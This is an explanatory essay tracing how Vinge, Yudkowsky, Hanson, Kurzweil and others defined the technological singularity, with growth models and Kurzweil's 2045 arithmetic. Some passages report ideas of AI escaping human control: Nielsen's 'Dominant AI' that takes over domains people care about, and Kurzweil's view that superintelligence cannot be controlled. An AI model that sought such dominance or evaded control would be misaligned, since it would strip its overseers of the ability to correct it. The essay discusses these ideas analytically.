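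Yudkowsky argues for the incomprehensibility in a message of 3 December 1996. He quotes the essay's account of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. He then imagines a mind for which each of these moves up a step. Whatever people can comprehend with effort, this mind finds obvious in retrospect, and whatever people can invent, it finds obvious. It would take in all human knowledge in one flash, as we take in a picture. He calls this step a Perceptual Transcend and says that one such step from now "is a Singularity for all intents and purposes". He adds that this is one model of a singularity, and he doubts that greater minds would repeat the step, since they would probably find something better.

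The essay also gives self-improving AI a central role. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces opening lines about what happens to the doubling of computer speed every two years once AIs do the research. Each doubling then takes two years of the AIs' own time. If the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, because the AIs now think twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years.

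The Australian writer Damien Broderick preferred the name "the Spike", and used it as the title of his 1997 book. He explained in 1998 that he chose it because technology's curve "resembles a spike on a graph of progress against time". He took Vinge to mean "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", a much milder idea than Yudkowsky's. *Excerpts from The Spike*, in a later edition, includes his reason for thinking the acceleration could last: "As one curve falls away, another takes up the slack."

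### The discussion of 1998

By 1998, the word "singularity" had so many uses that people debating it were often discussing different ideas. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, tried to fix this in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) by limiting the discussion to Vinge's version. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. An open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

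In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (June 1998) defined a singularity as an economy's switch from a slow mode of growth to a fast one. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, because they would rather consume now than wait for a return. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Hanson estimated from historical trends that the switch was about a century and a half away. His definition does not require a superhuman mind or involve anyone's failure to understand.

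The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his comment by distinguishing three things that people called the singularity, which he named Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence, and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition, or whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true but the future turned out to be predictable. Bostrom held that mature nanotechnology without superintelligence would not be a singularity, even though it would make progress very fast by today's standards. The first Transhumanist FAQ, drafted in 1998 and formally issued in 1999, leaned towards Verticality, describing a progress curve that becomes nearly vertical.

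Vinge's notion of the singularity was essentially that technology could plausibly create superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and that the progress which followed would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called verticality "just a plausible side effect". He also agreed with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that nothing had to become infinite, and with McCluskey that the worst thing about the name was its suggestion that something would.

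One criticism, from Hanson, was that self-improvement accelerates only if the task gets harder more slowly than the improver gets smarter. He asked readers to imagine an engineer who repeatedly makes herself 1% smarter, with the first improvement taking a year. If the task never gets harder, each round takes slightly less time than the one before, and her intelligence becomes infinite after 101 years. If each round is 1% harder than the last, every round takes a year, and she improves by 1% a year forever. If the difficulty rises faster than that, her progress slows down.

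Hanson thought that improvements usually do get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the productivity gained from further schooling eventually falls off. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers more capable for decades, but chips had kept improving at the same pace because the design work also grew harder. He added that a one-time gain in intelligence or speed lowers some costs and so raises output once, but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

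His examples show that smarter workers do not necessarily produce runaway improvement. They are weaker evidence about a case where the workers are also the product, because better chips in the 1990s did not design chips without human help.

Max More doubted the speed for more practical reasons and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

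Vinge said that critics most often attacked his claim that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly. He argued that creatures with general language have crossed a threshold, after which what they can understand depends mostly on how much they know about minds. He added that groups of people already manage systems that no single member could grasp. In his view, our picture of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending abruptly. He complained that calling the future unknowable had become a "mental block" and that Vinge's admirers were scolding anyone who tried to analyse it.

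Bostrom found Unpredictability too strong as well, because if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good one. He thought people could predict a fair amount, for instance from the values that the first superintelligence's creators gave it. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that we already know, from relativity and the theory of computation, some things that no machine will do. Nielsen was also the participant who focused on control. He read Vinge as assuming a "Dominant AI", one that takes over every area where people care about being dominant. He thought this far from certain, since a superintelligent machine might want something that people do not.

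Vinge softened his position on the goldfish comparison. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim, he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because of the vast amount of unconscious processing beneath it. On 7 September, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to timing.

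Vinge explained that he liked to consider many scenarios, some of which conflicted. He ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because people fail to manage the complexity of software. On 16 September Hanson gave up trying to pin down what Vinge meant, writing that he seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Two days later, when Yudkowsky listed technologists who believed in a "strong" singularity, Hanson asked whether it was clear that they all meant the same thing by it.

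In his comment, Yudkowsky shifted the definition from incomprehensible minds to the process that produces them: "Runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". The AI that starts this process could be far less capable than a human. His *Singularity Analysis*, a longer reply to More, Hanson and others, based the case on a particular design for a self-enhancing AI.

### Who came closest to "keeping pace"?

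| Writer | What speeds up | Is a superhuman mind required? | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis, 1995 | Computers that help to make computers | Not clearly | Understanding, then prediction |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Research by AIs | Yes | Understanding |
| Eder and McCluskey | Technology in general | No | Nothing in particular |
| Broderick, 1998 | Technology in general | Not in his definition | Prediction |
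| Hanson, 1998 | Economic growth | No | Nothing in particular |
| Sandberg, about 1998 | Society, science and the economy | Not stated | Prediction |
| Nielsen's reading of Vinge, 1998 | Machine intelligence | Yes | Control and prediction |
| Chislenko, 1998 | Many fields | No | Understanding and contribution |

Alexander Chislenko, who was designing economies of software agents, came closest to the keep-pace definition in his comment for Hanson. He expected periods of ever faster growth in many areas that would "keep running ahead of analytical and participatory abilities of non-augmented humans". The phrase covers both understanding and contribution, and the limit applies only to people without enhancements, as in Kurzweil's 2005 wording. Chislenko thought that research organisations might meanwhile understand the whole system better than ever.

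Chislenko was not defining the singularity, as he no longer believed in a single point at which development would speed up infinitely or break. He preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon", which different observers reach at different times. He wrote that if the test was whether people could predict the system they live in, the singularity had already arrived for most of them. He also distrusted the curves, because people had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, changing measures each time the old one slowed. He thought enthusiasts were choosing whichever curve was about to peak, whereas Broderick saw one curve taking over from another.

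Damien Sullivan described the singularity in terms just as close to Kurzweil's, but did so in order to disagree. As he understood the claim, even the people at the cutting edge of progress "won't be able to follow it as it happens". He found this implausible because the people who cause progress keep revising their ideas as they go, while those bewildered by it imagine watching it with their ideas unchanged. He also argued that a human mind can in principle work through anything a computer can, so a greater mind would differ from ours as a computer with more memory differs from one with less.

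Yudkowsky had already called that kind of equivalence "practically irrelevant" in 1996, because human brains might need billions of years to simulate what a greater mind takes in directly. The two writers could both be right, since something can be comprehensible in principle and still arrive much faster than anyone can comprehend it. A definition based on keeping pace concerns only the speed. Sullivan did not rule out a "practical singularity", in which minds a thousand times faster than ours overwhelm everyone else, though he thought it neither inevitable nor especially likely.

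The phrase "keep up" did appear in the discussion, but in nearly the opposite role. Sandberg observed that the growth of knowledge makes it "harder and harder to keep up", so people specialise and a project needs more of them. He listed this among the limits on fast growth, and used it to argue that no small group could get far ahead of everyone else.

The programmer Hal Finney suggested in the open debate that ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead while others hung back, which he called "social shear". Hanson answered that growth had long been like this, since there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. This is a serious difficulty for the keep-pace definition, because if society has never absorbed everything it invents, the definition needs another test for when society has fallen behind.

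The character in Stiegler's story is therefore closer to the popular wording than any of these writers. Kurzweil had no part in the argument. Hanson sent 34 invitations, including to Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler, but none to Kurzweil, and the long reading list on Sandberg's page includes nothing by him. These omissions are only indirect evidence about what Kurzweil had written by then, but they show that two people who knew this literature well did not yet associate him with the word "singularity".

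## How did Kurzweil define it, and how does that differ from Vinge and von Neumann?

Kurzweil was using "singularity" in the technological sense by February 2001. Since then he has defined it as a rupture in history, as a period of very fast change, and as the merger of people with AI. Only some of these definitions involve anyone falling behind.

Kurzweil does not say when he began using the word "singularity". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that he is not sure when he first became aware of the Singularity, and describes the process as "a progressive awakening". The earliest firm evidence of his using the word is a mailing-list message of 24 February 2001, in which J. R. Molloy copied a long text from Kurzweil's website called "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis", under a subject line describing the page as new. Kurzweil's collected writings date the same text, by then an essay,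 to January 2001, while a repost of Kurzweil (2001) is dated 7 March. The text discusses an article by the computer scientist Bill Joy that *Wired* published in April 2000, so Kurzweil must have finished the text after that. He may still have used the word earlier, in 2000.

By then other people were already using the word to refer to the speed of change, so Kurzweil did not start this usage. In the December 1999 issue of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, Michael Swaine connected it with the rapid pace of change and a resulting failure to predict the future. In a letter that the magazine published in March 2000, Yudkowsky objected that this was "not the historical meaning", though he admitted that people now often used the word that way. He thought that Vinge's idea had become mixed up with graphs that run off to infinity.

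### From a rupture to a merger

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defines the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured at the rate in 2000, the ten decades of the twenty-first century would bring 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, which add up to roughly the 20,000 years he expects for the century. He writes that progress this fast will "rupture our ability to follow it" and get out of our control.

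He then asks whether at some point humans cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answers, "With regard to unenhanced humans, clearly so." But he asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use that time to make themselves smarter still. Once they were a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress.

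Kurzweil's arithmetic is correct, since a million hours is about 114 years, but it accounts only for speed, not for the number of scientists or their greater intelligence. It therefore describes what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster, although Kurzweil plainly means a better kind of mind.

A few weeks later Kurzweil gave two definitions in one talk. In *The Singularity*, which the website Edge published on 24 March 2001, he repeats the line about a rupture and adds, "Some people have referred to this as the 'Singularity.'" Later in the talk he says he himself uses the name for a new era, "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". He expected it shortly before the middle of the century.

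He also told Edge that people who choose to stay biological "really won't notice it", except that machines will seem to be their "transcendent servants". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a rupture. Kurzweil says in the essay that the growth rates stay finite and that there only seems to be a break because our present viewpoint is limited. If the people with that viewpoint will not notice the singularity, it is unclear to whom history will seem to break. Perhaps he means that they will enjoy the results without being aware of the thinking behind them.

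By 2005 Kurzweil had come to define the Singularity mainly as a period of time. He opens the first chapter of his book by calling it "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He later describes it as the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking with our technology, and then as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". He acknowledges this variety, saying that the Singularity "has many faces".

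The definition closest to the popular one dates from the same year. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) first describes machines that match human intelligence, robots the size of blood cells in our bodies and brains, and an intimate merger of people with technology. He calls this "just the precursor" to the Singularity. He says machines will then improve their own design in ever faster cycles, until progress is so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it", and this "will mark the Singularity".

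So the merger comes before the Singularity in the questions and answers, but completes the Singularity in the book. Kurzweil's article *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006) still calls the Singularity a "future period" but puts the merger in the next sentence. He adds that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", which suggests that the merger would not restore the control he expected people to lose.

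In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil redefines the Singularity as the merger itself. He expects us to extend our brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and so gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave us. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. He still expects self-improving AI, but places it in the 2030s, on the way to the merger. He calls the word a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a change with our present intelligence, but adds that during the transition "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt", which is nearly the opposite of the popular definition.

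### Why 2045?

Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by comparing amounts of computing, not by estimating when people would stop being able to follow progress. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Kurzweil estimates that one human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. The computers made in a single year would therefore also perform 10^26 calculations per second, matching all living human brains combined.

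Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. He sets the threshold at the point when the computing capacity produced in a year is a billion times that of all human brains, or 10^35 calculations per second. He expected this in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billion should be the right multiple, or why matching the whole human race in one year would not already be disruptive. It also points out that the argument depends on software arriving in time, but includes no comparison of the rates of software and hardware progress. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough. He expected brain scanning to supply the software, with effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

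The growth rate is also a problem. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in twelve to fifteen years takes about thirty doublings, or one every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil thought that computing power was doubling about once a year and that the rate was increasing, so the date depends on that increase continuing. If computing power doubled only once a year, it would not reach the billionfold mark until the early 2060s. In the 2024 book Kurzweil gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, which would delay the mark to the early 2070s. His questions and answers of 2005 give a higher figure for 2030, equivalent to 10^19 for $1,000, but reaching 10^26 would still require twenty-three doublings in fifteen years.

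Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed what he predicts for it. In 2005, his billionfold figure referred to the machine intelligence created in that single year. According to IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), it referred to the growth of our whole "human machine civilization" by then. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their own "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, he writes of millions instead. Because these predictions measure different things and their figures differ by as much as a factor of a thousand, their agreement on 2045 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

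Kurzweil still stands by the forecast. According to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September 2026, he still expects human-level AI in 2029 and a merger that could raise human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The economist John Quiggin is more skeptical. His *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, introduced with the joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. That joke fits forecasters who keep pushing their dates back, but Kurzweil's date is 2045, as it was in 2005.

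### Who falls behind?

Kurzweil says that unenhanced humans will be unable to keep up, but the popular definition usually leaves out the word "unenhanced". He expects most people to be enhanced, and told Edge that "ultimately we'll all be doing this".

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil even treats people's inability to keep pace as an objection to his forecast. Some critics had argued that acceleration cannot continue because it would become too fast for humans to follow. He replies that it can, because machine intelligence will take over from biological intelligence and will not be limited to human speed. He sees the inability to keep up as a limit of biology, which the merger would overcome.

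An imaginary conversation in the same chapter shows how this would work. Molly, who lives in 2004, complains that she already has trouble keeping up and asks how she will manage during the Singularity. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, offers to be her assistant. She worries that he will keep her happy but uninformed. He assures her that she can understand what he is doing if she really wants to, though she would have to become enhanced. She can also stay as she is and let him look after her.

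Whether Molly keeps pace is therefore up to her, at least if enhancement is available. In the same year, one of two neighbours could understand the latest science while the other could not, and a definition that refers only to "humans" leaves unclear which of them counts. Kurzweil makes the problem worse by holding that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". If he is right, humans never fall behind, and the popular definition describes something that will not happen in the future he predicts.

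It is also doubtful whether Molly herself would keep up. Kurzweil treats biological intelligence as fixed and expects the machine part of our minds to keep doubling in capacity. In 2024 he wrote that by the time we connect our brains to the cloud, the nonbiological parts will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological ones. At a thousand to one, the brain Molly was born with would contribute about a tenth of one percent of the total. She would keep pace only because machines had replaced that brain in nearly all of her thinking.

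Kurzweil would base his reply on his view of identity. He told Edge that a person is a pattern and not a particular set of particles, like the shape water makes as it flows past a rock, which remains even as the water changes from moment to moment. On this view, Molly could replace her neurons and still be Molly. But the comparison works because the shape stays much the same, whereas Kurzweil expects Molly's mind to grow a millionfold.

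His optimism also depends on two separate forecasts, self-improving AI and devices that link brains to computers, coming true at about the same time. If the AI came ten years before the devices, everyone would be unenhanced for those ten years, and the popular definition would apply to everyone after all.

### The three men compared

| | Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
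| Cause | Ever faster technological progress and changes in how people live | The creation of superhuman intelligence, by any of several routes | Exponential growth in technology, leading to self-improving AI and a merger with it |
| What becomes impossible | Human affairs as we know them | Understanding the new world with present human models | Following progress without enhancement |
| Can humans take part? | Ulam does not say | Yes, if they become superhuman themselves | Yes, by merging with machines |
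| Date | None | 2005 to 2030 | 2045 |

Vinge and Kurzweil order cause and effect differently. For Vinge, the first superhuman mind causes the runaway, so the Singularity begins when that mind appears. Kurzweil instead has accelerating technology produce superhuman minds, which then keep the acceleration going until it becomes extreme.

Much of the gap between their dates comes from this difference. Kurzweil expects that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, conversing by text as convincingly as a person. In the 2024 book he adds that such an AI would already far surpass the best humans in most fields. That is close to Vinge's criterion for a Singularity, and 2029 is just inside his limit of 2030. The two men could therefore expect much the same events in the same years and still date the Singularity fifteen years apart.

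Kurzweil and Vinge also disagree about how much anyone can know in advance about life after the Singularity. Kurzweil has held since 2001 that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to say meaningful things about it, and he has written two long books doing so. He extends current trends past the event because he thinks they will continue smoothly through it. Vinge had no such trends to extend, because the new minds would determine the course of progress.

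### Four imagined futures

The definitions differ on whether some easily imagined futures would count as a singularity. The table includes two of Kurzweil's definitions because those in his 2005 questions and answers and his 2024 book often conflict.

| Imagined future | Von Neumann, as reported | Vinge | Kurzweil, 2005 | Kurzweil, 2024 | Popular definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, no superhuman minds | Yes, if life changes enough | No | Yes by effect, no by cause | No | Yes by effect, no by cause |
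| Superhuman AI, slow progress | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Augmented people keep up, others do not | Probably | Yes, if the augmented are superhuman | Yes | Yes | Depends who counts as human |
| Rapid machine runaway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless people merge with the machines | Yes |

In the first future, people and specialised software produce inventions so quickly that doctors hear of a treatment only after a better one has replaced it. No mind, human or artificial, is much cleverer than today's cleverest. This is Vinge's glut of technical riches. It seems to meet Kurzweil's 2005 test, since people cannot follow events, but it lacks the machines that were supposed to outpace them. Although people cannot keep track of all the inventions, each one still has a human inventor who could explain it.

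In the second future, an AI surpasses people in every subject, but running drug trials and building power stations still take years. Max More expected roughly this when he predicted a surge. This future meets Vinge's condition on the first day, whatever happens next, but it doesn't meet the popular definition, because people have time to read and understand the AI's work. They may have nothing to add to it, however, and if keeping pace means contributing, the answer in the last column changes to yes.

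In the third future, one surgeon in ten has an implant and can follow the new medicine, while the others cannot even read the journals. This is close to what Kurzweil forecasts, at least for the early stages. Whether it would count as a singularity for Vinge depends on whether the implant makes the surgeon superhuman or merely well informed. The popular definition cannot be applied until somebody decides whose failure to follow the medicine matters.

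In the last future, an AI redesigns itself over a few weeks and nobody has an implant. Nearly everyone would call this a singularity, but it does not fit Kurzweil's 2024 wording, because no merger takes place. He writes that if we fail to meet the challenges of these technologies "our very survival is in question", so he may regard a runaway without us as a failure to reach the Singularity. This future is a singularity under both Vinge's definition and the popular one, but the two definitions give different results for the first two futures. People usually picture a machine runaway, so they can easily miss that the definitions differ.

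### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky tried to sort out the confusion in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog in 2007. He gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The Accelerating Change school holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise forecasts. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in this school, along with the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Toffler. The Event Horizon school, represented by Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind and, in its strong form, absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, where Yudkowsky places Good and himself, holds that smarter minds will design still smarter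 ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the three schools' core claims support one another while their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. The trend is not a reliable guide if nobody can predict what such minds will do, or if the minds doing the research start to run at the speed of transistors, since progress should then outpace the trend. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's calculation for 2045, which extends the growth of computing through sixteen years of human-level AI.

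The scheme works less well for classifying people. Kurzweil's 2005 questions and answers describe machines that redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, which is the Intelligence Explosion, and his merger of humans and machines fits none of the schools. Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good, so he belongs in two schools. By 2007 he had also given up the claim of absolute unpredictability, if he ever literally believed it. Yudkowsky illustrates that claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does, but a much weaker player could still predict that it would win.

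The popular definition, the point at which humans can no longer keep up, isn't the central claim of any of the three schools either. Yudkowsky criticizes definitions that lack separate premises and conclusions, such as the Extropians' definition of the singularity as the time of fastest progress. The same criticism applies to the popular definition unless someone adds a reason to expect that point and an account of what follows. Good's idea of self-improving AI supplies the reason.

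Later readers simplified the scheme. The LessWrong wiki credits Yudkowsky with the three schools and associates each with one person: Kurzweil with accelerating change, Vinge with the event horizon, and Good with the intelligence explosion.

### How the history became blurred

Kurzweil's own account of the word's history probably did much to connect him with the 1990s. In the 2001 essay he listed von Neumann, Good and Vinge. In the 2005 book he again sets out to explore "the history of the word itself", but adds his own books of 1989 and 1999 to the list. He says, accurately, that the first predicted machines more intelligent than people and the second described a growing intimacy between human and artificial intelligence. He does not say that either book called this the Singularity. In the 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he uses the word "singularity" for the Big Bang. But readers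 who find these books in a history of the word will naturally assume that both used it.

Journalists have since conflated the dates of Kurzweil's definition and his forecast. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, says that Kurzweil has long believed in a singularity in which humans and machines merge, then immediately describes his 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Nothing in the passage is false, but it suggests that the definition is as old as the forecast.

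Kurzweil also read his own theory into von Neumann. In his 2005 book, he writes that von Neumann made two important observations, acceleration and singularity, and he explains the first as the idea that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits many kinds of growth. Kurzweil calls the remark the first reference to an event capable of "rupturing the fabric of human history", a phrase of his own. *QuickStudy: The singularity*, on the German site Computerwoche, mistakenly dates the conversation with Ulam to 1958, a year after von Neumann died.

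Vinge has sometimes received too much credit. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that Vinge coined the term and that the Event Horizon was its original meaning, although Ulam's article had appeared 24 years before Vinge first used the word. *What is the Singularity?*, a 2001 Kurzweil Library explainer, likewise traces the oldest sense, a point where existing models of reality stop being valid, to Vinge in 1982. According to Quiggin's review, which has the sequence about right, the word apparently arose between Ulam and von Neumann, and Vinge and then Kurzweil popularized the idea.

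Vinge based his definition on superintelligence, but remarked that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. Kurzweil also expects superintelligence, but he defines the Singularity by the speed of change or by the merger of humans and machines. Press accounts of his view differ too. Fortune describes a moment when "strictly biological" humans can no longer comprehend technology's advance, and IEET describes a point beyond which things are "hard to imagine". Futurism quotes Kurzweil on multiplying human intelligence through a merger, then defines the singularity as the moment when machines become smarter than people.

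## Can accelerating growth produce a singular point?

Accelerating growth reaches infinity at a definite date only if its doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. Neither exponential growth, on which Kurzweil bases most of his forecasts, nor the faster double-exponential growth he also describes meets this condition. A singularity under the popular definition can still have a date, but that date has to come from a human limit, such as how quickly people can follow change, rather than from the growth curve.

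### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose some measure of technology, x, starts at 1 and grows at first by 5 percent a year. In exponential growth that rate never changes, so dx/dt = kx, with k = 0.05. The solution is x = e^(0.05t), which doubles about every 14 years and reaches about 148 after 100 years. After 1,000 years it is a 22-digit number, which is still finite.

In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², so the growth rate rises with x. If it is 5 percent when x is 1, it is 10 percent when x is 2 and 20 percent when x is 4. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which doubles at years 10, 15 and 17.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into twenty years, and at year 20 the formula divides by zero. Yudkowsky's AI researchers, whose doublings all fit into four years, follow the same pattern.

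Double-exponential growth lies between the two. Its growth rate also rises, but it depends on time rather than on x. If the rate starts at 5 percent and itself grows by 5 percent a year, each doubling takes less time than the last, but infinitely many doublings would still take an infinite amount of time.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
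| 15 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 5.6 | Infinite |
| 100 | 148 | About 10^64 | No value |

Anyone with ten years of slightly noisy data would struggle to tell which curve the data followed. The difficulty is worse than the table suggests, because there are other equations between the first and the last. If dx/dt = kx^a, x becomes infinite whenever a is even slightly greater than 1. With k = 0.05, this takes 20 years if a is 2, 200 years if a is 1.1, and 2,000 years if a is 1.01, but it never happens if a is exactly 1. No historical record of technology is good enough to distinguish an a of 1.01 from an a of 1.

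### The knee of the curve

An exponential curve has no "knee", the term Kurzweil often uses for the point where slow growth seems to turn explosive. If you plot the example above for 100 years on ordinary graph paper, the line stays near the bottom for decades and then shoots up, reaching half its final height about fourteen years before the end. If you plot it for 200 years, it again reaches half its final height about fourteen years before the end, in year 186, and its height at year 100 is less than 1 percent of its final height. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

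In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plots the number of Internet hosts on linear and logarithmic scales. On the linear chart, the Internet seems to appear suddenly in the mid-1990s, while on the logarithmic chart it grows steadily. He fairly concludes that the explosion was predictable. But he also mentions that the public didn't notice when the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, while everyone noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time. Because 80 million is large compared with the number of people, the knee that people experienced came from the Internet's size relative to the population rather than from a change in its growth rate.

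Kevin Kelly's essay "The Singularity Is Always Near" criticised Kurzweil's use of exponential growth. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity. This reading doesn't require a point of infinity, but it doesn't supply a date either because, as Eder and McCluskey object, a horizon of foresight recedes as time passes.

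### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns is the general claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage provides the tools for the next. He models it mathematically for computing, first in the 2001 essay and then in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

The model begins with W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use computers to design computers. So dW/dt is proportional to W, and both quantities grow exponentially.

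That was too slow for Kurzweil's data, in which the doubling time of computing power per dollar had fallen from three years to one over the twentieth century. He therefore added a third quantity, N, the resources spent on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to N times V, which produces a double exponential, but neither this model nor the earlier one becomes infinite in finite time. The final formula in the 2001 essay mistakenly has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is faster than exponential growth but slower than a double exponential. The appendix has the right form.

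The result depends on how N behaves. Kurzweil assumes that spending rises by the same percentage every year, whatever the computers can do. But when he states the law in words, he describes a feedback in which people devote more resources to a process as it becomes more effective. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, N would be proportional to W, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date.

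Moravec (1999) had already worked through this case in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, using the same letters V and W. He first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add to W at a steady pace, the result is ordinary Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do. If computers do the work instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens if people keep working at their steady pace while the computers gradually overtake them.

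Moravec thought the first assumption was surely too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He weakened the assumption step by step and was surprised that the equations still produced a singularity until he reached V = W. The singularity returned when he assumed that the number of computers also grew with knowledge, which made their total power proportional to W².

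| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power | Exponential |
| The same, with spending that rises exponentially over time | Double exponential |
| Knowledge grows in proportion to W + W log W, to allow for network effects | Double exponential |
| The same as the first, with the number of computers rising in proportion to knowledge | Singularity |
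| Each advance multiplies power, and computers produce the advances | Singularity |

Kurzweil lists several singular equations in the appendix, including dW/dt = W². He rejects them because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge", given finite matter and energy, and because the data so far look like a double exponential. Yet he also calls it conservative to assume that power is only proportional to knowledge, since he believes independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If he had included that multiplication in his equations, they would have produced the infinity he rejects.

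His physical argument is sound, but it is an objection to every curve in the table. Double-exponential growth would also run out of matter and energy, only later. Kurzweil accepts this and expects the limits to constrain growth within a couple of centuries. The model then describes very fast growth that eventually levels off, with no break in the curve.

### Infinity on a Friday

One famous formula did reach infinity, and its date has just passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". It was about population, not technology. They collected 24 estimates of the number of people in the world, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

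N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and N approaches infinity.

The reasoning behind the formula resembles Kurzweil's. Most animals compete for food, so a crowded population grows more slowly. But people can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and colleagues supposed that a larger population would overcome nature better and grow faster. The rate of increase is then roughly proportional to N², as in the hyperbolic example, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining.

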